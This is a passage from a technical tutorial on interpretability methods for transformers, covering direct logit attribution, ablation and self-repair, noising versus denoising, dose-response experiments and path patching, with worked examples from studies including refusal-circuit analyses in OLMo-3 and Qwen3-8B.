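With $\sigma$ frozen, a component's attribution is exactly the direct effect of replacing its output with zero. If $\sigma$ is recomputed, the attribution is only an approximation, because removing a component usually changes $\sigma$, which rescales every other component's contribution. Suppose a head contributes 0.6 to a logit, the rest of the model contributes 10, and removing the head shrinks $\sigma$ by 2%. The rest then contributes $10/0.98 \approx 10.2$, so the logit falls from 10.6 to 10.2, a drop of about 0.4 compared with the attribution of 0.6.

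Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this gap for every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. On average, the attribution differed from the direct effect by 49% of that effect's size. They then fine-tuned the model to work with a constant in place of $\sigma$, and the error fell to zero. The 49% applies to the raw logit of the correct token. For a logit difference, the error depends on the logit difference produced by the rest of the model, so anything that shifts all logits equally cancels. Oskin recommends measuring the predicted token's logit minus that of the strongest competing token for the same reason. In raw logits, the ratio of the actual to the predicted effect of removal was even negative on GPT-2.

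A few neurons seem to affect the output mainly through $\sigma$. The last MLP of GPT-2 Medium contains "confidence neurons", which have large output weights but change all logits by about the same amount, so their attribution to any logit difference is close to zero. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three of these neurons with their averages, which noticeably changed the model's loss. The same replacement had no effect in the version without layer normalisation.

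### Asking what writes a direction

Nothing in the derivation requires $w_y$ to come from the unembedding matrix. For any direction $v$ and any layer $l$,

$$v\cdot z^l = v\cdot z^0 + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\big(v\cdot a^k + v\cdot m^k\big),$$

so the same arithmetic shows which components wrote along $v$ by that layer. The cut-off is useful because a head in layer 20 can only read what earlier layers wrote. No normalisation enters if the projection is of the raw stream.

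Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, asked a similar question about refusal in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from Ai2. The target was a narrow channel of about 13 dimensions at the last token before the model's answer, where the decision to refuse can be read. Head 23 of layer 16 had the largest share of the total score of any attention head, at 11.7%. The top ten heads accounted for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. MLPs supplied 38% of what the model wrote to this channel, and 30% in Llama-3.1-8B. None of the top ten heads simply copied a signal for harm or for moral content.

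The contributions must add up to the total, so summing them checks the arithmetic. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson's first reconstruction came to 3.05, where 1 is exact. Properly accounting for the normalisation brought it to 0.9999.

A spread like this is compatible with a single-direction explanation, since later layers may still read only that one direction. But the head with the largest contribution can't be called the source of the signal. The projection also measures only what each component writes directly, so it misses the effect of an early MLP that causes a later component to write the signal.

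### Why late components score highly

McGrath and colleagues found that early layers can have large total effects but almost no direct effect. Attribution to the output therefore ranks early components low even when the prediction depends on them, and it assigns no contribution to a component that affects the output only by changing what later components compute.

Oskin found that the later half of the GPT-2-sized model received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. But removing the 16 top-ranked components in the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half, so the difference in causal importance was small. Models trained by others did not always show this bias in direct credit toward the later half.

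Late layers also produce outputs that the unembedding matrix can decode. Oskin could characterise neurons by the predictions they helped to drive for 1 or 2% of neurons in the first layers, about half by layer 8, and 95% in the last layer. Earlier in the network, the vocabulary can be the wrong basis. When Oskin scored connections between middle components by projecting the writing component onto the vocabulary, the scores had a correlation of −0.02 with what the reading component responded to. Expressing both components in the basis of the reading component's layer raised the correlation to 0.28, which is modest but better than a random control in 76% of cases.

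In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) address this problem by interpreting each component according to where its output goes. They trained small transformers on tasks such as sorting and copying, then converted them into readable programs, which required describing what the MLPs did. If an MLP feeds the model's output, they project what it writes onto the vocabulary, after applying the matrices of any later heads that carry it there. If it feeds a head's query or key, they look at which pairs of positions it makes the head match. They present this as an adaptation of the logit lens that, unlike the original, correctly accounts for effects through other paths.

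In the indirect object task, the S-inhibition heads affect the model's prediction mainly by changing the name movers' queries. Projecting the S-inhibition heads' output onto the vocabulary would still produce a ranked list of tokens, as it does for any vector, but the list would describe a side effect and not the change in queries.

### Credit for a write that later heads erase

Early components can score too high as well as too low, because attribution counts whatever a component writes as if it stayed in the stream until the end. Elhage and colleagues had speculated that some components clear space in the stream by deleting what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case of this in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with eight heads per layer.

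They measured how much of a vector $b$ is present in another vector $a$ with the projection ratio

$$\text{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}.$$

They ran the model on 300 samples of its training data, taking $b$ as the output of head 0.2 and $a$ as the stream at successive points. The ratio rose to about 1 after head 0.2 wrote to the stream and stayed there through layer 1. It fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2 and together erased a median of 90.7% of its output.

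To test whether the six heads were responding to head 0.2, the researchers subtracted its output from the input they used to compute their values. The ratio after layer 2's attention then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the six heads using head 0.2's output.

Janiak and colleagues next measured how erasure affects attribution. On 30 samples, they took the model's top two predictions at every position and attributed the logit difference between them. For the six erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that came from reading head 0.2. The erasing heads' contributions had a correlation of −0.70 with head 0.2's, and the fitted slope was −0.61. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the contribution attributed to head 0.2.

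The researchers also built four prompts to exploit the flaw. On one of them, "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits, and head 0.2 appeared to contribute to this preference. But the head's attribution barely changed when they replaced its input with unrelated text 300 times. It favors "bottom" by about the same amount whatever the prompt is about, so it cannot be using the prompt to choose "bottom". The same replacement strongly changed the attributions of four other high-scoring heads.

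Janiak and colleagues conclude that head 0.2 does not directly contribute to these predictions. Under the definitions used here, it does have a direct effect, but an indirect effect through layer 2 cancels much of it. Attribution counts the direct effect as head 0.2's contribution and assigns the indirect effect to the erasing heads, which can then seem to suppress "bottom" independently of head 0.2.

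The problem also comes partly from the baseline, because attribution implicitly compares a head's output with zero. Comparing it with the head's output on another prompt would have given head 0.2 almost no credit on the four prompts. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and combining attribution with activation patching. Their evidence comes from one head in one small model, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

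### A head that output attribution ranked 292nd

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) gives an example of the opposite error in a much larger model. Frank looked for the heads in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, that turn detection of politically sensitive content into a refusal. The study used pairs of prompts, one sensitive and one a matched control. For each of the model's 1,152 heads, Frank projected the head's output onto refusal tokens minus the first word of the normal answer, then took the difference between the two prompts.

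Heads in the last layers dominated this ranking, with a head in layer 35, the final one, at the top. Head 17.17 came far down the list, but other measurements placed it much higher:

| Measurement | Result for head 17.17 |
|---|---|
| Output attribution, 24 pairs | 149th of 1,152 |
| Output attribution, 120 pairs | 292nd of 1,152 |
| Writes along a "sensitive minus control" direction, heads up to layer 17 only | 2nd |
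| Weakening a detection direction in one head at a time, 24 pairs | 6th |
| Swapping one head's activations between the paired prompts, 120 pairs | Strongest combined result of the ten heads tested |

The head ranked between 277th and 314th under four related definitions of the output direction, so its rank of 292nd was not specific to one choice of tokens. The direction variant did detect the head once the cut-off excluded later heads from the ranking.

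The swap test in the last row is noising and denoising under other names. Its score was based on the drop in the likelihood of the control prompt's answer when the model was given the sensitive prompt instead. Putting the head's activations from the control run into the sensitive run reversed 1.13% of that drop, and the reverse swap reproduced 0.34% of it. Frank calls a head with both effects a trigger candidate. The effects are small but unlikely to be due to chance, since none of 10,000 random sign flips of the data produced a combined score as high.

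The two results differ by 0.79% of the gap, which is the interaction effect. About 70% of the head's contribution in the sensitive run therefore depends on the rest of the model also being in its sensitive state, which suggests that the head does little on its own.

Frank then removed head 17.17 and repeated the output attribution for six later heads. Five contributed less, and the sixth contributed more. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, removing the head reduced later contributions by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for random heads at similar depths. So the later heads depend on head 17.17 to some extent, and part of their measured contribution to the output reflects its influence. In similar tests on the leading candidates in two other models, three of five later heads weakened in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma-2-2B.

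These results don't establish that head 17.17 is the cause of refusal. Frank tested only ten heads by swapping, so a stronger trigger may be among the other 1,142. Frank describes the head as an upstream trigger that depends on the later heads, and notes that the attribution and likelihood scores measure internal effects, which may not carry over to the text the model generates.

MLPs also supplied about 23% of the direct attribution on the 120 varied pairs and about 61% on prompts about a single topic. In a separate swap test, scored along the "sensitive minus control" direction, the strongest MLP layers had larger effects than head 17.17. Frank did not break the MLPs down further, so it is unknown which of their features matter or what they feed into.

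### The case for the readout

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which traces how small parts of a model's weights affect one another, argues that direct effects give the clearest picture of what a part does. A component's total effect also includes the responses of everything after it, which depend as much on the later components as on the one under study. An ordinary gradient mixes direct and indirect effects, so the paper's method separates them. But the argument applies to direct effects on any reader, including a head many layers later. The model's output is only one reader, and for an early MLP it may be an unimportant one.

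Attribution also takes very little compute. Testing all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B by swapping activations on 120 pairs, with four runs per head and pair, would take about 550,000 runs. Attribution needs one run per prompt, 240 in total, and covers every MLP as well.

The method's main limitation, that it misses indirect effects, matters much less near the end of the network. Only the final normalisation comes after the last MLP, so the MLP's direct effect is its total effect unless it acts through the normalisation scale $\sigma$, as the confidence neurons do. Heads in the last layer can act indirectly only through that MLP.

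Attribution also partly predicts the effect of removing a component. Oskin found a correlation of 0.60 between a component's share of the credit and the drop in the logit when it was deleted. Deleting components with less than 5% of the credit caused an average drop of about a third of a logit, compared with over two logits for those with more than 15%. Removing the 128 top-ranked components together changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 random components changed at most 5%.

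The sizes of the contributions are less reliable than their ranking. When Oskin removed the top 4, 16 or 64 components at once, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50% of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components partly compensated (self-repair). A ranking that works for strong direct contributors can still place an important early component too low to make a shortlist. A researcher who tested only the 100 highest-ranked heads in Qwen3-8B would have missed head 17.17 on both sets of prompts.

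## Patching or removing one component at a time

Measuring a component's direct contribution to the output misses its effects through later layers. Replacing the component's output and letting the later layers recompute measures its total effect, which for an early MLP includes what later heads do with its output. But the total effect also includes any change in later components that compensates for the loss, so a component can contribute a lot in the intact model and still seem unimportant when it is removed.

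### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Removing, or ablating, a component means replacing its output with zero (zero ablation), its average over many prompts (mean ablation) or its value on another prompt (resample ablation). Mean ablation deletes only what varies between prompts, while zero ablation also deletes any constant part of the output that later layers rely on. Resample ablation inserts a value that the model does produce, but that value carries information about the other prompt. McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacement prompts per measurement because the effect of a single replacement varied so much.

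The replacement prompt also determines which part of a behaviour the experiment tests. In the indirect object task, replacement prompts with three unrelated names no longer repeat a name. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used these prompts to rank GPT-2 small's 144 heads by noising, induction head 5.5 came second. With prompts that only swap the two names, all four induction heads fell outside the top 26.

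Zero ablation can distort a head's measured effect by changing the final normalisation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) compared the three methods on a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. The normalisation scale shrank on every token under zero ablation, on 98.75% under mean ablation and on 90.66% under resample ablation. A smaller scale amplifies whatever remains in the residual stream. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. No attention head or MLP comes after this layer's heads, so only the normalisation could have caused the rise. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation.

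### The discovery of self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the first clear case of self-repair in 2022, when they removed the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small and other heads took over the copying. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three name movers changes a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backup name movers does 1.9 times the damage predicted from the heads' individual effects.

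Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so could train it to work without them. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation by finding the same behaviour in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They called the behaviour the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads to replace severed ones.

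In McGrath and colleagues' examples, removing an attention layer made one later attention layer contribute more, while most of the others hardly changed. The late MLPs normally lower the logit of the model's top prediction, which the researchers call erasure, and they lowered it less once the attention layer supporting that prediction was gone. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where almost all of it came from the MLPs. The removed layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in compensation there.

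Rushing and Nanda then looked for self-repair after removing single heads on ordinary text. They defined it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many late heads in several model families showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

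Some of the repair came from a few neurons in the last MLP. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most responsive neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many such neurons had counteracted the head's prediction and did so less when the head was removed. The neurons involved varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens studied. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanistic explanation.

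### Splitting the repair into parts

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found a way to account for all of the repair in the indirect object task. They zero-ablated heads that retrieve the right name from the prompt, and compared the direct contribution lost, $D$, with the actual drop in the logit difference, $H$. The gap is the total repair:

$$D - H = R + B + N.$$

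Here $R$ is the change in the contribution of the copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of a name that other heads have retrieved. The negative name movers in the GPT-2 small circuit described earlier are an example. $B$ is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. When Gupta and colleagues removed the ten strongest retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, the repair was 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 and the other components for 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for normalisation.

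Rushing and Nanda had estimated a larger role for normalisation, roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treated this number as a rough guide. The estimates probably differ in part because Rushing and Nanda measured the correct token's whole logit, and rescaling the stream changes a large logit more than it changes the difference between two names.

The amount of repair also depends on model size. Gupta and colleagues removed similar amounts of direct contribution from six Pythia models, then repeated the experiment while holding the responding heads at their clean values. The table gives the results for three of the six models, in logits.

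| Model | Direct contribution lost | Drop in logit difference | Drop with backup heads held | Drop with backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

In the smallest model, removing heads that supplied 0.8 logits slightly improved the result, so the change in the result alone would suggest that those heads do nothing. Most of the compensation came from the suppression heads. These subtract about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model, so the larger model can compensate much less by reducing suppression.

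Large individual responses can also add up to a small net response. In the 12B model, the attention heads' net response was only 0.07 logits, but holding the selected backup heads fixed raised the damage by 0.30. When the suppression heads were also held fixed, the damage exceeded the direct contribution lost, so the remaining components were adding to the damage.

### Noising and denoising find different heads

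As derived earlier, noising measures a component's natural indirect effect (NIE), denoising measures its pure indirect effect (PIE), and the two differ by the component's interaction (INT) with the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored every attention head both ways and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ by one word. For the indirect object task, it was 0.919 with swapped names but 0.509 with unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15. This problem could easily go undetected when a method is tested on artificial models. In 99 of 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from hand-written programs for benchmarking, every interaction was below $10^{-5}$.

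The heads of the indirect object circuit show where the disagreement comes from. The values are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs with unrelated names, and the ranks are out of 144.

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
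| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Restoring head 9.9 in a corrupted run (denoising) raises the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting it in a clean run (noising) lowers the difference by only 0.294. Head 9.9, the strongest name mover, therefore ranks 12th by noising. Noising also underrates the four backup heads that behave like name movers, which rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising.

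Denoising misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Noising ranks all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, while denoising ranks only head 5.5 there. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name for these heads to detect, so restoring one of them changes almost nothing.

The top three heads by denoising are the three name movers, so a researcher who used only denoising would attribute the behavior to late heads. The top four by noising are three S-inhibition heads and an induction head, which supply the information that steers the name movers. These scores are averages over very different prompts, and for 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompts was larger than its mean.

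### Removing several components together

In the same model, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 26 circuit heads with values from the unrelated-name prompts, and the logit difference fell by 4.75 on average. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68 on average, and the drop was smaller than with the 26 heads on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

Replacing only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so those heads help while the circuit is intact. But when the circuit had already been replaced, replacing them too raised the logit difference by about 1.08, so they had been pushing towards the wrong name. A single score can't describe their contribution because its sign depends on whether the circuit is intact.

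MLPs interact in the same way. One test task gives GPT-2 small a prompt such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" and asks it to complete the second year so that it is later than the first. Removing MLP 1 alone lowered the score by 0.374 and removing MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517, but removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, because each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other. Removing MLP 0 together with any one of the next three MLPs lowered the score by less than the sum of their separate effects, as with the early MLP that feeds a late head in the earlier worked example.

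Vaidyanathan and colleagues also checked which backup name movers become more important once the three name movers are knocked out. Three of the four that behave like name movers barely changed, but head 10.2's NIE rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2's NIE went from −0.36 to 0.24, so it hurts the task in the intact model and helps after the knockout.

### From removal to dose

A removal experiment compares only two states of a component, so it cannot show how the rest of the model responds in between. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied a signal continuously. They tested four instruction-tuned models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. The models had to answer "True" or "False", and the score was the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong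 answer's.

In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's values with those it had on the partner statement cut the score by between 52.7% (Llama-3-8B, one neuron) and 56.6% (Mistral-7B, two neurons). An MLP neuron writes along one fixed vector, so this is good evidence for a compact explanation of the verdict. But over 40% of the score remained, so the core cannot be the whole explanation.

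Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on one statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. The dose $\lambda$ sets the activation to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a+a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a-a'}{2}.$$

A dose of 1 is the clean run, −1 is a full swap with the partner, and 0 is the midpoint, where the neuron carries no information about which statement the model received. Every ordinary ablation corresponds to some dose, but the researcher does not choose it. Setting the activation to zero gives $\lambda = -(a+a')/(a-a')$, which can be far outside the range from −1 to 1 if the two activations are similar. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but in the indirect object task the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 8% of prompt pairs for name mover 9.9 and for 40% for name mover 9.6.

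The researchers next measured how other parts of the model responded. They picked directions whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, and 81 of these were downstream of a core. At each dose, they replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, and recorded the resulting loss of score as the direction's contribution $E_r$. Between −1 and 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

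$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

The intercept $\text{own}_r$ is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the core. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. It was negative for 52 of them, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, and positive for 16, which they call relays. A counterweight contributes less to the verdict as the core's signal gets stronger. The contribution of one counterweight in Gemma-2-9B rose from −2.1 in the clean model to +3.9 as the researchers reversed the core's signal.

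They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½, where the median error was 9% of the direction's response range. Because the test doses lie between the fitted ones, this shows a smooth response but does not rule out a gentle curve. The response levelled off beyond a full swap. The weights alone also partly predicted the size of the slopes. Directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output had larger slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models.

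### Standing opposition or dormant backups

In the usual account of self-repair, backups are inactive until a primary component fails. To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure twice how much removing each head matters, first in the intact model and then after removing the name movers. They rank heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup name mover outranked a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score computed from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the response is specific to the name movers.

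Ahmad and colleagues argue that a counterweight responds to the core at all times by opposing it, and that removal experiments measure the end of this opposition rather than a backup switching on. A backup that switched on would have a flat response until the signal fell below some level, and then the response would rise, but the responses they found were linear.

The search by Gong and colleagues cannot separate the two accounts, because it measures only two states. For example, a head with $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -0.5$ contributes 0 in the clean model, 0.5 at the midpoint and 1 after a full swap. It looks dormant in the clean model and active after a removal, but its contribution rises linearly, with no switch.

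Intermediate doses can distinguish them. Ahmad and colleagues tested such doses on the indirect object task, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they tested responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. Negative name mover 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886. Backup heads 11.2 and 10.2 came next, at −0.127 and −0.084. These two backups also had the largest increases in effect in the knockouts by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, so the same backups responded in two quite different experiments.

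Two other backup heads, 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The last exception, negative name mover head 11.10, had a curved response because it receives much of the core's signal through head 10.7. When the researchers controlled head 10.7 along with the core, the response of head 11.10 became linear.

The evidence better supports standing opposition for the heads that respond most in this circuit. Head 11.2 is the clearest case, since it works against the right answer even before any component is removed. The broader claim that self-repair has one mechanism needs more evidence. The main experiments cover one task at one answer position, and the directions came from a list chosen for their readable output weights. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues traced more of the repair to other components than to the suppression heads, and nobody has tested whether those components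 respond along a line.

### Pinning the components that would compensate

Researchers can also stop the compensation while they measure. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) take this idea from philosophical work on causation. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so comparing the outcomes with and without her throw shows no effect. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, the comparison shows that the bottle breaks only when Suzy throws.

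The fact held fixed is called a witness. In a language model, the witnesses $W$ are components downstream of the patched set $M$, pinned at their clean values (marked here without a prime):

$$\text{NIE}_{M;W} = Y(r, M, W) - Y(r, M', W).$$

$M'$ is the corrupted value of the patched set, and $r$ is the clean input to the rest of the model, which recomputes as usual. In the indirect object circuit, ordinary noising gave the name movers a score of 0.14 and the backups 0.74, which reverses their roles in the intact model. Averaging over different choices of witnesses gave the name movers 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

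Pinning every downstream component as a witness leaves only the direct effect, so an early MLP that works entirely through later heads scores zero. Pinning only the backups avoids this but requires knowing which components they are, so *Slaying the Hydra* averages over many possible sets of witnesses.

Scoring every combination of patched components and witnesses is impossible in a large model, so the paper introduces a search method called JuntaLearner. It gives each candidate component an adjustable inclusion score, repeatedly draws sets according to those scores, and patches the components in each set together. It then uses gradients to favour sets whose corruption does the most damage. The sets start large, so that a primary component and its backup can be drawn together, and shrink during the run to separate the important components from the rest.

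In tests on attention heads in three models and five tasks, JuntaLearner with one configuration per model performed about as well on average as exact noising one head at a time. On a scale where 1 is the best possible score, it scored 0.65 against 0.64 for how much removing the selected heads damages the task, and 0.48 against 0.47 when the score also penalised damage to other tasks. Tuning the configuration for each task raised JuntaLearner's scores to 0.67 and 0.54. On Llama-3.1-8B, a run took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact noising.

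Most of the improvement came from patching sets of heads, and the evidence that pinning witnesses helped was mixed. Pinning all eligible witnesses lowered every score on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, pinning made the selected heads more specific to their task, but removing those heads did less damage and keeping only those heads preserved less of the behaviour.

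## Path patching: isolating one route through the model

A total effect doesn't show whether an early head writes the answer directly or changes what a later head copies. Path patching separates these cases by letting the change in the early head's output reach only a chosen receiver. Wang and colleagues developed the technique to trace the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends starting with coarse patches of the whole residual stream and using path patching last, to test which components interact.

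### Four forward passes

Path patching needs a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt, a sender and a receiver. In the original version, the sender is one attention head. The receiver is the query, key or value input of one or more later heads, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes the logits.

1. Run the corrupted prompt and record every activation.
2. Run the clean prompt and record every activation.
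3. Run the clean prompt again, giving the sender its output from pass 1 and freezing every other head at its output from pass 2. Let the MLPs and the normalisation recompute. Save the value that arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the clean prompt a last time and change only the receiver, which gets the saved value. Everything after it recomputes as usual.

The score is how much the logit difference changes from the ordinary clean run to pass 4. Wang and colleagues averaged this change over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Pass 3 cuts every route from the sender to the receiver through another head, and pass 4 cuts every route that bypasses the receiver.

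The score therefore combines the sender's effect on the receiver with the receiver's total effect on the output. If a receiver has little effect on the output, all its senders get low scores, even those that change it strongly.

### Tracing the indirect object circuit backwards

The search starts at the logits, and the heads it finds become the receivers in the next step. The example is again "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

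| Step | Receiver | Heads with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Final stream at the last position | 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raise the logit difference; 10.7 and 11.10 lower it |
| 2 | Queries of the name movers at the last position | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| 3 | Values of the S-inhibition heads at the second "John" | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 |
| 4 | Keys of the induction heads at the token after the first "John" | 2.2, 4.11 |

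At step 2 the researchers patched paths into the name movers' queries rather than their keys or values. They left out the values because the name movers' value matrices appear simply to copy tokens, and the keys because "Mary" comes so early in the prompt that its key probably holds little information about the task. Patching the paths from all four S-inhibition heads to the queries at once moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".

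Step 3 shows why the receiver's inputs need separate tests. When Wang and colleagues repeated it with the S-inhibition heads' keys, they found three more heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9). Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also acted through the keys, but in the opposite direction to their effect through the values, so a single score for either head would combine two opposing effects.

The researchers then checked what information the heads from step 3 pass on. Patching in their outputs from sentences with an altered position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. So these heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John". Step 1 alone could not have found them because they write at an earlier token.

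The search describes the intact model. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers only when they repeated step 1 after knocking out the three name movers. Freezing the other heads in pass 3 stops them from compensating for the sender (self-repair). But the heads after the receiver can still respond in pass 4, so the scores at steps 2 to 4 may understate how much a path normally contributes.

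Researchers still use this backward search. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) traces four groups of heads this way, starting from late heads that raise the logit of the correct object. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) tests queries and values separately in five stages and keeps the heads whose corruption does the most damage at each stage. The resulting circuit was right 89% of the time, while random heads managed only 34% and the whole model 100%.

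### What counts as direct when MLPs recompute

Pass 3 freezes the other heads but not the MLPs. Suppose a head writes $h = 2$, and a later MLP reads it and writes $n = 2 \times \text{ReLU}(h-1) = 2$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The logit is $h + n = 4$. The cost of setting $h$ to 0 depends on the MLP:

| | Head writes | MLP writes | Logit | Cost |
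|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2 | 2 | 4 | |
| $h = 0$, MLP frozen | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $h = 0$, MLP recomputed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The vector the head writes accounts for 2, and another 2 arrives through the MLP. Wang and colleagues would count all 4 as direct, while McGrath and colleagues would count only the first 2. Both numbers are correct, but treating the 4 as the strength of that vector overstates it by a factor of two.

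Each MLP between sender and receiver doubles the number of routes combined in this way. Three MLPs (9, 10 and 11) come after head 9.9, so its "direct" effect on the logits covers eight routes, only one of which avoids every MLP. Eight MLPs lie between duplicate-token head 0.1 and the values of S-inhibition head 8.10, so a single arrow in the circuit diagram represents 256 routes. The later MLPs in GPT-2 small are necessary for this task, and such arrows may include some of their contribution, which this version of the method cannot locate.

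Some later studies kept the convention. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) recomputes the MLPs in every pass on GPT-2 Medium, following Wang and colleagues. Others freeze everything between sender and receiver. In that case, pass 3 reduces to arithmetic, which *Observable Propagation* (2023) writes as

$$x_{\text{patched}} = x_{\text{clean}} - o_{\text{clean}} + o_{\text{corrupted}},$$

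where $x$ is the receiver's input and $o$ the sender's output. In the example, this gives $4 - 2 + 0 = 2$. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025), a study of models that score how well a document answers a query, also freezes all other activations. So does *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026), which restores every downstream component to its original value.

In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) corrupt the sender, let the whole model recompute with nothing frozen, and copy the receiver's altered output into a second clean run. They say that the result cannot separate direct communication between two heads from effects that pass through other heads or MLPs, and that the arrows in their diagrams mark dependencies, not verified paths.

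| Version | Held at clean values in pass 3 | Routes included in "sender to receiver" |
|---|---|---|
| *Observable Propagation*, *Pathway to Relevance* | All other heads and MLPs | The residual stream only |
| Wang and colleagues | All other heads | The residual stream and any chain of MLPs |
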